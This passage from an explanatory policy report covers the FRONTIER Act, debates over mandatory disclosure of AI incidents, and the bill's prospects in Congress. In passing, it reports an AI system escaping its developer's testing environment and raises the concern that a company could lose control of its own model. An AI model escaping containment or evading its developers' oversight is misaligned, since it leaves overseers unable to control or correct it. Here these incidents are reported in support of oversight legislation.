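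Sacks has a point about hacking, because restricting an American model does little good once a Chinese one can do the same thing. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because a rival Chinese model doesn't make it less important to know whether an American company has lost control of its own model. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, which suggests that even a developer that wants to find such problems can miss them. Egan and her coauthors also argue that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the national interest.

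Some Republicans agree that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### Prospects in Congress

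In August another sponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

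Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take the majority. Many of them disliked the draft's limits on state laws, so a new version may leave the states more room. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has already called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).
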